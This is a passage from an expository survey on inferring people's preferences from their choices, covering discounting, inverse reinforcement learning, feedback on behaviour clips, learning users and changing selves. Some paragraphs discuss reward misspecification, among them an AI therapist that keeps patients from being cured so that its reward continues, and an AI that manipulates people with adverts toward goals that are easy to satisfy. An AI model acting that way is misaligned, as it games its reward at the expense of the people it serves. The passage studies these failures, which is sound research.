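Skalse and Abate combined each type with Boltzmann choice and asked what unlimited data would reveal. For naive and sophisticated people, behaviour reveals only the differences in worth between options available in the same situation. Any two sets of rewards that give the same differences therefore produce identical behaviour. With geometric weights, this ambiguity is fairly harmless, because the same plan is best under both sets for anyone who uses the same δ. With other weights, the ambiguity can hide what a person cares about.

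Tom has the rewards from the original gym example, while Rob likes owning a gym membership but gets nothing from being fit. Rob's numbers follow from Skalse and Abate's definitions but are not in their paper.

| | Tom's reward | Rob's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | +1 |
| Working out | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits of the workout | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

Both men are naive and have the same hyperbolic weights. Joining has a discounted value of +1 for Tom, who expects to exercise, and +1 for Rob, who expects to go home. Once they have joined, working out has a discounted value of −1 for each. Because every option has the same discounted value for both men, even their random lapses occur equally often. Without discounting, however, Tom's best plan is to join and exercise, for a total of 13, while Rob's is to join and go home. An assistant that encouraged both men to exercise would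 therefore help Tom but annoy Rob.

Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment of this type, as long as at least one choice affects where the person ends up. Their proof applies if the person's weights and the weights the observer wants to use fall by different proportions at the first step. Whatever the person's true rewards are, some other set of rewards then fits the same behaviour but leads to different behaviour under the observer's weights. If the weights match at the first step and differ later, the problem still arises in some environments. So an observer of a hyperbolic discounter can't work out from behaviour alone what a consistent version of that person would do.

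The theorems show that misleading alternatives exist, not that a sensible observer would believe them. An observer's prior could reflect the fact that few people join gyms because they enjoy being members. The theorems also concern behaviour in only one environment at a time. If someone offered Tom and Rob a treatment with all the benefits of exercise and none of the effort, only Tom would pay for it.

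An earlier simulation shows that an observer can badly misjudge a person's values by assuming the wrong model of how she makes choices. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019) describes a dieter whose choices come from two systems, one fast and one slow. The fast system assigns a reward of 1 to a donut and 0 to a kale smoothie, while the slow system, which reflects her diet, assigns −1 to the donut and +1 to the kale. The slow system decides, but overruling the fast one takes effort in proportion to the fast-system reward she gives up.

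Suppose the effort of resisting subtracts 3 units of value for each unit of reward given up. Resisting the donut today is worth 1 − 3 = −2 and eating it is worth −1, so she eats it. Now suppose she chooses today what to eat tomorrow, with δ = 0.6 for the fast system and δ = 0.99 for the slow one. Resisting is then worth −0.81 and eating the donut is worth −0.99, so she orders the kale.

In the main experiment, simulated dieters with an effort cost of 5 walked around a grid that contained a donut and kale. From a distance, they took detours around the donut to reach the kale, but if they started close to the donut, they ate it. The researchers then applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to many of these walks, supplying the true discount rates. A version that assumed a single, consistent planner inferred that the dieters liked donuts, since nothing else in its model could explain why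 they ate them. Its estimates would have favoured giving a dieter a donut over giving them nothing. Versions with the correct two-system model inferred that only the fast system's reward for donuts was positive.

However, a model with two systems could still lead to the wrong inference. In some simulations, the fast system's rewards depended on what the dieter would really do later, while in others they were based on the assumption that she would always give in. A program built on that assumption made the same mistake about donuts as the single-planner version when it was applied to dieters who looked ahead.

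### Goals or mistakes

The two-system study treats the slow system's rewards as what the dieter really wants. Someone else could argue that she wants donuts and that the diet is the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour can't settle such disagreements, even if the observer prefers simple explanations.

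Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both parts. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

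Suppose a man keeps missing his train. Each row of the table accounts for everything he does.

| What he wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| To catch the train | He underestimates how long packing takes |
| Nothing | He would act this way whatever he wanted |
| To do exactly what he is doing at each moment | He always takes the most rewarding action available |
| To avoid doing what he is doing at each moment | He always takes the least rewarding action available |
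| To miss the train | He pursues the opposite of what he wants, and underestimates how long packing takes |

The second row contains the first part of the proof. A planner that ignores rewards and just produces the observed behaviour is compatible with any reward function, so behaviour alone rules out no goals. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does to try to help, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

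Scientists often face many explanations that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They then show that the absurd explanations do very well by this standard:

1. Any explanation that fits will reproduce the man's behaviour if someone runs its planner on its reward function. It therefore contains a full description of his behaviour, and can't be much shorter than the shortest such description.
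2. The three explanations in the middle of the table need only that description and a few extra lines of code. For example, one of them gives a reward of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else. They are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be.
3. The last row comes from the first by putting a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner. It is almost exactly as simple as the first row, and its goal is the opposite.

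Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how large each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, thinking about the digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side, so a sensible explanation contains information about whoever is judging as well as about the man. The claim that the sensible explanation is considerably longer is a conjecture. The proof of the rest depends on using a reasonable programming language, since anyone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Ranking programs by running time as well as length does not put the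 sensible explanation first either.

People nevertheless work out each other's goals every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These can't come from observation alone. Boltzmann choice is one such assumption. It implies that people pick better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the explanation that a man who regularly catches his train wants to miss it. It doesn't rule out the explanation that he wants to do exactly what he does, so an observer also needs to assume something about rewards, such as that they depend mainly on results and not on each movement he makes.

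The programs in the previous section all rely on assumptions like these. Evans and colleagues could tell temptation from preference because they allowed only a few kinds of planner. Stronger assumptions make the inference easier, but they also make a confident but wrong answer more likely, as with the program that recommended donuts.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls instead of folding. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may hope to seduce her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but for different reasons. If she were a computer program, someone could read the code to find out which explanation was right, provided they knew that a variable labelled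 as the chance of winning really stood for that. It is much harder to find out what the parts of a human brain stand for.

The same ambiguity affects changes in what people want. If an AI system shows people manipulative adverts and they buy the product, they may now want it, or the adverts may have made them act against goals that haven't changed. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both accounts can fit everything people would do with and without the adverts. A system that assigns even a small probability to the first account may have a higher expected score if it pushes people towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

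### Means or ends

An observer who knows a person's δ and how she plans can still mistake a means for an end, as in the case of Miriam's flu shot. de Font-Reaulx proposes a formula that keeps the two apart. The total worth of an outcome o is its own reward plus the difference it makes to other outcomes, x₁, x₂ and so on:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

In its simplest form, the impact on an outcome x is

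Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

Here P(x|o) is how likely the person thinks x is if o happens, and ¬x means that x doesn't happen. The first bracket is what she expects if o happens, and the second is what she expects if it doesn't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that flu is worth −10 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0, and she thinks the shot cuts her risk of flu from 20% to 5%. Her expected loss falls from 2 to 0.5, so the impact is +1.5. If the shot itself is worth −1, its total worth is +0.5 and she gets it. If she were already immune, the impact would be zero, the total would be −1, and she would not get it. Under the Bellman equation, her position after the shot would be worth nearly the same in both cases, because that worth includes all the good health that follows, even what she would have had anyway.

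de Font-Reaulx's main reason for separating means from ends is that it lets an observer predict preferences that nobody has ever shown. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never met him or seen him near a scorpion. He infers it from the health and safety that nearly everyone wants.

The formula shows how worth arises from rewards and beliefs, but it doesn't recover rewards from behaviour. To do that, the observer needs to know what Miriam believes about the shot, or to see what she does when her beliefs change. If she learns that she is immune and stops going to the clinic, she valued the shot as a means. The formula also omits the discount factor δ, so the observer would have to multiply an impact that arrives k steps later by δᵏ.

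### How a small confusion can cause a large failure

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows with a simple example that an AI system that rewards the means as well as the end can produce the worst possible result, even though the means usually lead to the end.

The example has three states. The starting state is worth 0 per step, the means is worth −1 and the goal is worth M, which is large. An agent that tries to leave the starting state succeeds only with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches the means, where it can either stay or move on to the goal. From the goal it goes straight back to the start. The best policy is always to keep moving, and it earns on average

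ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

per step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.97. Now suppose the agent learns a slightly wrong reward function, which gives the means +5 instead of −1. If it stays at the means for ever, it earns 5 per step by its own reckoning, whereas moving on to the goal would earn it only about 1.03, because it would spend nearly all its time waiting at the start. So it stays, and the person it is supposed to help gets −1 per step. Any learned reward for the means above 0.99, or about 1% of the reward for the goal, is enough to trap it.

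Marklund and colleagues proved a general result for this example. Suppose the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and each state's long-run worth, with long-run worth making up at least some fixed share. However small that share is, the agent ends up with −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. The failure requires a rewarding state that is hard to revisit and an unrewarding state that leads to it and is easy to stay in.

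Some real tasks have both features. In an earlier Atari experiment, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists first ask patients to resist the urge for about a minute, then gradually extend the time. An AI system that learned to treat those short periods as valuable in themselves might repeat them forever, because a cured patient would stop coming and the reward would end. Marklund and colleagues leave a proof for more realistic environments to future work and expect the errors in real learned rewards not to be such neat mixtures.

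### Comparing outcomes instead of actions

The confusion can arise in a common method of training AI systems on human feedback, in which people compare two short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer. The method assumes that people are more likely to choose the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the clip. But people also think about what will happen next. Marklund and colleagues proved that if they do, and both clips show a single step from the same starting point, the method learns the long-run worth of each state and treats it as the reward.

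In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how people make these comparisons. They taught participants a game in which a van earns $50 for a delivery and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, with a small cost for each square it crosses. Because they had set the rewards, they could check which rule best explained people's choices. After removing participants who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

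The study compared partial return with regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. If the van drives two squares towards its destination in one clip and two squares away in another, both clips have the same partial return, but driving away has more regret. Regret predicted people's choices better. It gave their actual answers a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing, so neither model predicted individual choices well. With a few dozen comparisons, systems trained on the regret model learned to play nearly perfectly more often than those trained on the partial-return model. With several hundred or more, both models were good enough.

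Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher partial return, but it can reverse the purpose of a task. A robot that loses 1 unit per step until it reaches its destination should hurry, while one that gains 1 unit per step should never arrive. Comparisons of equally long clips can't distinguish these two cases if people judge by partial return, but they can if people judge by regret.

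Regret assumes that people know which behaviour is best. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed a model that doesn't. A person scores a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards inside it plus the worth she expects from whatever follows:

score = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1) + V(s_T)

Here T is the number of steps in the clip, s_T is its final state, and V reflects her own beliefs, right or wrong. The observer estimates r and V together instead of assuming V is correct.

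If Miriam prefers a clip in which she gets a flu shot to one in which she doesn't, her choice reflects both her feelings about the needle and her beliefs about flu. To separate the two, we can ask her to compare a day on which she gets the shot with an ordinary day on which she is already vaccinated. Both clips end with her vaccinated, so V is the same and cancels out. If she prefers the ordinary day, she doesn't enjoy the shot and must get it for what follows.

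Marklund and Van Roy proved that the clips don't need to end in the same place if there are enough comparisons. They assume that some reward function represents the person's preferences between possible futures, and that she prefers a clip exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. Any r and V that fit all her choices then give the correct ranking of possible futures, even if she is wrong about how the world works. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the rule for scoring clips is an assumption about how people turn goals into choices.

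In one test, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed the robot could leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite side, so she also placed a high value on the other corners. Their choices differed, but the program recovered the same goal from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to do this accurately when the two clips in every pair ended in different places, and fewer when they always ended in the same place. No real person will answer 15,000 questions about one goal, so the choice of clips matters a great deal in practice.

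The method also requires more from people than IRL does. They have to see how each clip turns out and judge whether it serves their goals, whereas IRL needs only a record of what they did.

Comparing clips doesn't remove the need to know δ. Knox and colleagues point out that if a clip has only one step, its partial return is the same for every δ, because the first reward always has a weight of 1. Under the partial-return model, one-step clips therefore contain no information about patience, and the learning program must be given the right δ along with the data. Developers had already used one-step comparisons to train several language models. Under the regret model, δ affects even one-step comparisons, and Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited data would identify rewards and a δ that together lead to the right actions. This δ need not be the person's own, since different combinations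 of rewards and δ can lead to the same actions.

The bootstrapped-return formula, with each term discounted, implies that a small change in the clips can reveal the person's own δ. Suppose a woman prefers a day with a massage to an ordinary day 88% of the time, when both days end in the same way. The log-odds are 2, which is β times the difference in reward. Now she compares two-day clips that contain the same two days in opposite orders and have the same ending. The log-odds of preferring the massage first are 2(1 − δ). If she chooses the massage first 55% of the time, the log-odds are 0.2, so δ is 0.9 per day. This works only if the order doesn't affect how much she enjoys each day, and it measures only the drop in weight from the first day to the second. Longer clips would be needed to test whether later drops are the same.

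## When the person is still finding out what they like

The woman who compared days with and without a massage already knew how a massage feels. Someone who has never had one can only guess, and an observer who takes her choices at face value will mistake her guesses for her values. If she books a massage and hates it, she stops booking, and one odd choice in a long record does little harm. But if her first massage happens to be a bad one, she may avoid massages for years, and her choices will look just like those of someone who really dislikes them.

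### Why bad first impressions last

People go back to things they overrate and discover their error, but they avoid things they underrate, so they don't learn that they were wrong. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. *The road not taken* applies the same reasoning to first impressions of other people. If you avoid someone who seemed unapproachable, you never find out how pleasant talking to them would have been.

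Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the effect occurs even if people only try something less often after a bad start, rather than avoiding it completely. The proof covers several learning rules, including the update rule of the past-experience sum. Suppose a new drink is on average as good as the usual one, but each cup is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. With δ = 0.9, a good first cup raises a neutral person's preference to 0.1, and she drinks ten more. A bad first cup lowers it to −0.1, and she drinks only one more. Her expected preference is then 0.035 after a good first cup and −0.09 after a bad one, which averages to −0.028 for a drink that is really worth 0. At δ = 0.5 the average is −0.125, because a single bad cup counts for more.

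The learning model in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* has a similar weakness. Its learners get stuck with a safe option if they weight recent experiences heavily or nearly always choose whatever looks best. Careful reasoning only partly solves this. Denrell also considered ideal statistical learners, who allow for how little evidence they have. Their average opinion is correct, but if they sample more after a good start, more than half of them end up with an opinion below that average.

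Evidence from real people is mixed. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert ran two experiments in which the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk, contrary to the hot stove effect. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, participants chose between options while one of them gradually got better or worse. Those who saw only the results of their own choices later picked the better option 67% of the time after a decline, but only 44% of the time after an improvement. Among participants who also saw what the option they had not chosen would have paid, the figures were 64% and 52%, so missing information explains at most about half of the gap.

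### What an observer can recover

Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning. In their model, a learner chooses repeatedly among several options and sees the reward each time. The observer sees the choices but never the rewards, and keeps estimating what every option is worth to the learner. Their example is a film service whose user tries many genres before deciding she likes thrillers most. They also cover tasks in which each action changes the learner's situation, where the observer estimates Q instead of the immediate reward. They do not discount future rewards, so δ in the future-consequence sum is 1.

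The observer has to assume something about how the person learns, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two possibilities. One is a "no-regret" learner, whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of choices she makes. Regret is the reward she would have earned by always choosing the best option, minus what she earned. If it equals the square root of the number of choices, for instance, her average regret per choice is 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000.

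The other is a Boltzmann learner, who chooses by the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β, using her current estimate of what each option is worth. Her estimates must converge on the truth quickly enough to satisfy

Σ maxₐ |R̂ₜ(a) − R(a)| ≤ f(T), summed over steps 1 to T

Here R̂ₜ(a) is her estimate of option a at step t, R(a) is its true reward, and f(T) grows no faster than T^α for some α below 1. The sum of her largest errors at each step may keep growing, but the average per step must shrink towards zero.

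The observer's success depends on the goal. The easiest goal is to recommend a good option, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure success at this by the reward someone would lose by following the recommendation. A harder goal is to match the choice probabilities that the true rewards imply under the Boltzmann rule. The researchers also measure the largest error in the observer's reward estimates across all options.

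| Observer's goal | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a good option | Possible: copy her last choice | Conjectured |
| Match the choice probabilities | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| Recover the size of each reward | Impossible in general | Possible: average her choices |

Copying works because the observer loses exactly as much on each copied action as the learner lost on it one step earlier. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most the learner's regret plus 1, where the extra 1 covers the first guess. In tasks with several situations, the observer copies the learner's last action in each one and may lose up to 1 more per situation.

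This guarantee covers the total loss, so a single recommendation can still be terrible if she has just tried something terrible. Recommending the option she has chosen most often is safer. Suppose she has four options and a total regret of 100 after 10,000 choices. She must have chosen her most frequent option at least 2,500 times, so it can't be more than 0.04 worse than the best one.

However, the observer can't always infer the size of her preferences. Suppose she watches thrillers from the first day and never tries anything else. Thrillers may be worth 1 to her and comedies and horror films 0, or all three genres may be worth ⅓. She has no regret in either case. Any estimate will be wrong by at least ⅓ for some genre in one of the two cases, no matter how long the observer watches her.

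That result covers every no-regret learner, including those who never explore. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, showed that the observer can do much better by knowing the learner's rule for exploring. Under one such rule, the learner tries all the options in turn and drops any that is clearly worse than the best so far. The worse an option is, the sooner she drops it, so the observer can use the timing to estimate how much worse it is. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, a standard version of the rule implies that an option she drops after 100 tries is about 0.86 worse than the best, and one she drops after 400 tries is about 0.43 worse.

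Guo and colleagues proved that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tries, and that no method can do substantially better. A person who spends more time on bad options therefore gives an observer more information about them. But if someone tries options at random for a fixed period and then sticks to the best, her choices reveal only her favourite, not how bad the others were. Guo and colleagues did not cover learners who choose partly at random, as people often do, and left them to future work.

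### Why averaging works for a Boltzmann learner

Suppose β is 2 and the film watcher has chosen thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror films 10%. Dividing the log-odds by β, as in the tea example, makes thrillers worth ln(2)/2 = 0.35 more to her than comedies, and ln(6)/2 = 0.90 more than horror films. The observer can recover only the differences between rewards, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix the sum of the rewards in advance.

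These shares include her early, ill-informed choices. But her total error grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the effect of those early choices on the shares shrinks to zero. Chance variation in the shares also fades. If her total error grows like the square root of T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster.

The method works because she keeps trying every option. With a fixed β, she keeps watching horror films about 10% of the time indefinitely, and these repeated mistakes let us infer how much she dislikes them. They also make her regret grow in proportion to the number of choices, so she is not a no-regret learner.

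The rewards of rarely chosen options are still hard to infer. If β is 2, mistaking a share of 2% for 1% changes the inferred reward by 0.35, while mistaking 51% for 50% changes it by only 0.01. The guarantee applies only after she has tried every option, which could take a long time in a catalogue of thousands of films. The observer also has to know β.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer of a Boltzmann learner can also match her choice probabilities, with a total error that grows like the square root of T. They proved that such a method would also give good recommendations. A weaker guarantee for recommendations already follows from their result on averaging. If no estimated reward is wrong by more than *e*, the option with the highest estimate is at most 2*e* worse than the best. This guarantee gets worse when some options are rare, but the conjectured one would not.

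### Does the past-experience sum converge?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not apply their convergence condition to the past-experience sum, but the calculation is short. Take the man who tastes the same new tea every morning, and treat his preference as his estimate of its value, u. After t tastings his preference is u(1 − δᵗ), so his error is uδᵗ. The errors add up to

u(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = uδ/(1 − δ)

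This limit is u times the mean lag, or 9u at δ = 0.9. The total never exceeds it, so the condition holds. An observer who knows β can therefore work out how much he likes the tea by averaging his choices. The condition would still hold if he tasted the tea only when he chose it. If he always had at least a 5% chance of choosing it, his expected total error at δ = 0.9 would be at most 200u.

Now suppose the tea varies from cup to cup, so each experience is u plus random noise with variance s². His preference then never settles, because the latest cup always has the same weight. In the long run, its variance is

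s²(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

If δ is 0.9 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, his preference is wrong by about 0.37 on average, however long he has been drinking the tea. The total error is about 370 after 1,000 cups and 3,700 after 10,000. Because it grows in proportion to the number of cups, the condition fails. The same is true for any constant δ below 1. An equal-weight average of his experiences would meet the condition, because its error shrinks as he drinks more cups.

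The observer's estimate can still be useful when the condition fails. Suppose u is 1 and β is 2, with the same δ and noise. If the man's preference settled at u, he would choose the new tea 88% of the time. With the noise, he chooses it 85% of the time, and an observer who averages his choices will estimate u as 0.87. If he tastes the tea only when he chooses it, he chooses it 83% of the time and the estimate falls to 0.79. This is the hot stove effect again. After several bad cups he drinks the tea less often, so his low opinion of it lasts longer. More data will not remove either error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to random rewards.

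### Earlier simulations of learners and helpers

Before these theorems, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulations to study what happens when an observer overlooks learning. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a simulated robot helped a person choose among four slot machines, each of which paid 1 or 0 with unknown probability. In each of 50 rounds, the person suggested a machine and the robot decided which one to play. The person saw the result, but the robot saw only her suggestions. The researchers trained a neural network to help each of five kinds of learner, and another to help someone who already knew which machine was best but sometimes chose at random. The table shows how much each learner's total reward changed with the robot's help.

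| How the person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the machine with the best record | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each machine as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours machines that might be good, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plans her exploration almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

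When the robot didn't account for the person's learning, it did harm in four of the five cases. Even with the right model, the near-perfect planner lost a little because the robot was imperfectly trained. Chan and colleagues proved that the harm from ignoring learning can be permanent. If the person always suggests the machine that looks best so far, and the robot always plays the one she has suggested most often, the two can settle on a poor machine and never discover a better one.

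A poor learner can be easier to help than a good one. The person who switches machines after every loss does badly alone because she keeps leaving good machines. But her next suggestion always shows whether the last play won, so the robot can work out every reward. With the robot's help, her average regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

In another version, the robot chose in each round between playing a machine itself and letting the person play. After training, it acted in three stages. It first played all the machines evenly so that the person could see the rewards from each, then let her choose for a while, then played the machine she had come to prefer. The robot skipped the first stage when it was trained with someone who already knew the best machine.

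Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that in tasks with several steps, a learner's choices can reveal more about her preferences than the choices of someone who has finished learning. Suppose two buttons each produce an apple or a banana with equal probability. A person who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices reveal nothing about her taste in fruit. If a learner gets an apple from the left button and presses it again, she probably likes apples. To infer this, the observer needs to see which fruit she got, but doesn't need to see how much she enjoyed it.

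The main test used a simulated agent on a five-by-five grid with a hole and two goals. Each goal was worth a whole number from 0 to 4, which gave 25 combinations and a 4% chance of guessing the right one. After 181 attempts by a learning agent, an observer who assumed it had finished learning gave the true combination a probability barely above 4%. The earliest attempts were the most misleading. An observer who allowed for learning but had one setting of the learning rule wrong usually did much better. In one set of tests, this observer gave the true combination a probability of at least 20% across most of the range of wrong settings.

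Chan and colleagues' results are less reassuring about assuming the wrong learning rule. A robot trained for one kind of learner sometimes lowered another kind's reward by more than two units. Neither study included real people, and nobody knows exactly what learning rules real people follow.

### When someone else decides what you try

In all of these simulations, the options are visible. In practice, companies often decide which options people come across. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) model a consumer who has fixed tastes but does not yet know them. A provider, such as a streaming service, offers her bundles of goods. She notices only how much she enjoys each bundle as a whole, then uses all her past experiences to estimate what each good in it is worth to her.

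Della Lena and colleagues proved that a person learns all her tastes only if the bundles she consumes keep varying enough to separate every good from the others. If coffee and cake are always served together, she can have a thousand servings and learn what the pair is worth to her, but not how much of the pleasure comes from the coffee. For bundles of a standard size, she learns fastest by trying one good at a time, each equally often.

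A provider who knows what a person misjudges can stop her from finding out. Suppose coffee and cake are each worth 1 to her, but she thinks the coffee is worth 1.2 and the cake 0.8. Both together are worth 2, as she expects, so on average she has no reason to revise either estimate. A provider who doesn't know her tastes can still slow her learning by repeating the combinations she has had most often, or speed it up by separating them. Della Lena and colleagues compare the repetition to recommending whatever is already popular.

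An experience can also change her opinion of something she did not consume. If she has usually had coffee with cake, and coffee alone turns out better than she expected, she will credit the coffee with more of her past enjoyment and the cake with less. The past-experience sum can't represent this, because it makes her preference for each option depend only on her experiences of that option.

In the model, a monopolist sometimes earns more by helping a consumer discover a good and sometimes by prolonging her mistake about what she likes. Della Lena and colleagues illustrate these theoretical results with box-office figures, treating films as bundles of actors, but do not offer this as a test. Still, the model identifies a real problem for anyone who infers tastes from a platform's records. If a listener has never played any jazz, that may be because the platform never offered her any.

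### Signs that someone is still learning

A simple check is to compare the earlier and later parts of a record. Suppose a woman chose thrillers for 12 of her first 50 films and 30 of the next 50. The share rose by 36 percentage points, about four times the standard error of 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. A narrowing range of choices also suggests learning, for example if her first 20 films came from eight genres and her latest 20 from three. But tiredness or a change in the catalogue can also narrow her choices.

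A person's reactions to results are better evidence of whether she is still learning what she likes. A learner tends to repeat a choice that went well and drop one that went badly, while someone who already knows her options has less reason to react to a single result. Biele and colleagues found that their participants repeated a risky choice more often after a win than after a loss. But the payoffs in those experiments kept changing, so it made sense for participants to keep learning.

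The timing of changes can help separate learning from a real change in taste. If she is learning about fixed tastes, most of the changes should come in the first few tries of each option, whenever those happen. A large change after hundreds of tries more likely means her taste, or the option itself, has changed. This test fails for someone with a constant δ and noisy experiences, because their preferences never settle.

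A researcher who finds signs of learning can let people practise before she starts collecting data. Giles and Chan's results support this common precaution, because the early attempts misled their observer most. But practice doesn't undo the hot stove effect, since people may still have a false dislike when they finish practising. The researcher also loses the practice choices, which would be informative to someone with a good model of learning.

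The alternative is to estimate how people learn along with what they want. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on the early attempts of 12 people who were learning to steer a robot arm. They used the trained network to plan how the arm should teach 10 other people, who steered it better with this help than when they practised alone. The participants were learning how the arm moved, not what they liked, so the method still needs to be tested on tastes.

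Whichever method they use, researchers should record how often each person has tried each option, and treat the value of a rarely tried option as unknown, not low. They can then offer that option again by itself, so the person can tell what caused the reaction. One sample is rarely enough if the person's δ is high.

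## Deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count

A researcher may know exactly how a person's judgements will change and still not know which of them to act on. If the hunter asks for help booking a hunting trip while she still approves of hunting, booking it serves her present judgement and talking her out of it serves a later one. A δ fitted to her behaviour describes how fast she changes her mind, but using that δ, or any other, in the judgement sum is an ethical choice about which of her judgements deserve weight.

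*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of Aneri, who has job offers from the police and a conservation service. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and once hers had adapted, police work would suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her now.

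Suppose, with invented numbers, that Aneri rates a life in conservation at 6 and always would. She rates a life in the police at 3 now, but would rate it at 7 from the second year onwards. With one-year steps, the judgement sum gives conservation 6 at any δ and the police 3(1 − δ) + 7δ, or 3 + 4δ. The police score higher only if δ is above 0.75. Aneri could know all these numbers and still not know which δ to use.

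### Present preferences

Counting only present judgements means setting δ to 0, which favours conservation for Aneri. The best argument for this is that she has to make the decision now. Pettigrew points out that a person who weighted her self in fifty years as heavily as her present self would feel alienated from her own decisions, since she may share few memories or values with that future self. Relying on present judgements also protects her from people who claim to know what she will come to want.

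Another of Pettigrew's cases supports this view. Deborah wants a baby and has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she conceives now, though, she will probably love that particular child so much that she will be glad she didn't wait. Her later approval is predictable and sincere, but it seems a poor reason to conceive now.

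Erik's case is a challenge to relying on present preferences. His pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at the age of ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but will probably hate it at ninety. A defender of present preferences can reply that what Erik wants now is to enjoy himself, and that rollercoasters are only a means to that. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) doubts that this kind of reply covers every case. When someone becomes a parent and starts to prefer family life to evenings with friends, it is hard to name one underlying preference that stayed the same.

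People can also want their present preferences to change. Giang, for example, values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it a little less. One could therefore keep δ at 0 and ask people which preferences they would prefer to have. But Pettigrew notes that these higher-order preferences often change along with the ordinary ones. Someone who prefers being childless may also prefer to keep that preference, then reverse both preferences after having a child.

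### What a person would think on reflection

Ideal-advisor theories hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of her would want for her. Reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls, is the state someone reaches by adjusting her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Both ideas explain why some preferences seem to deserve little weight. If Miriam refuses a flu shot because she believes it causes flu, a better-informed Miriam would want her to have it.

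No δ corresponds to an ideal advisor, because the judgement sum averages judgements that a person will actually make, and she may never become fully informed. If t counted hours of careful reflection instead of months of life, letting δ approach 1 would give her judgement at the end of the reflection, provided it has an end. If a person has reached reflective equilibrium and stays there, all her later judgements are the same, so every δ gives the same V.

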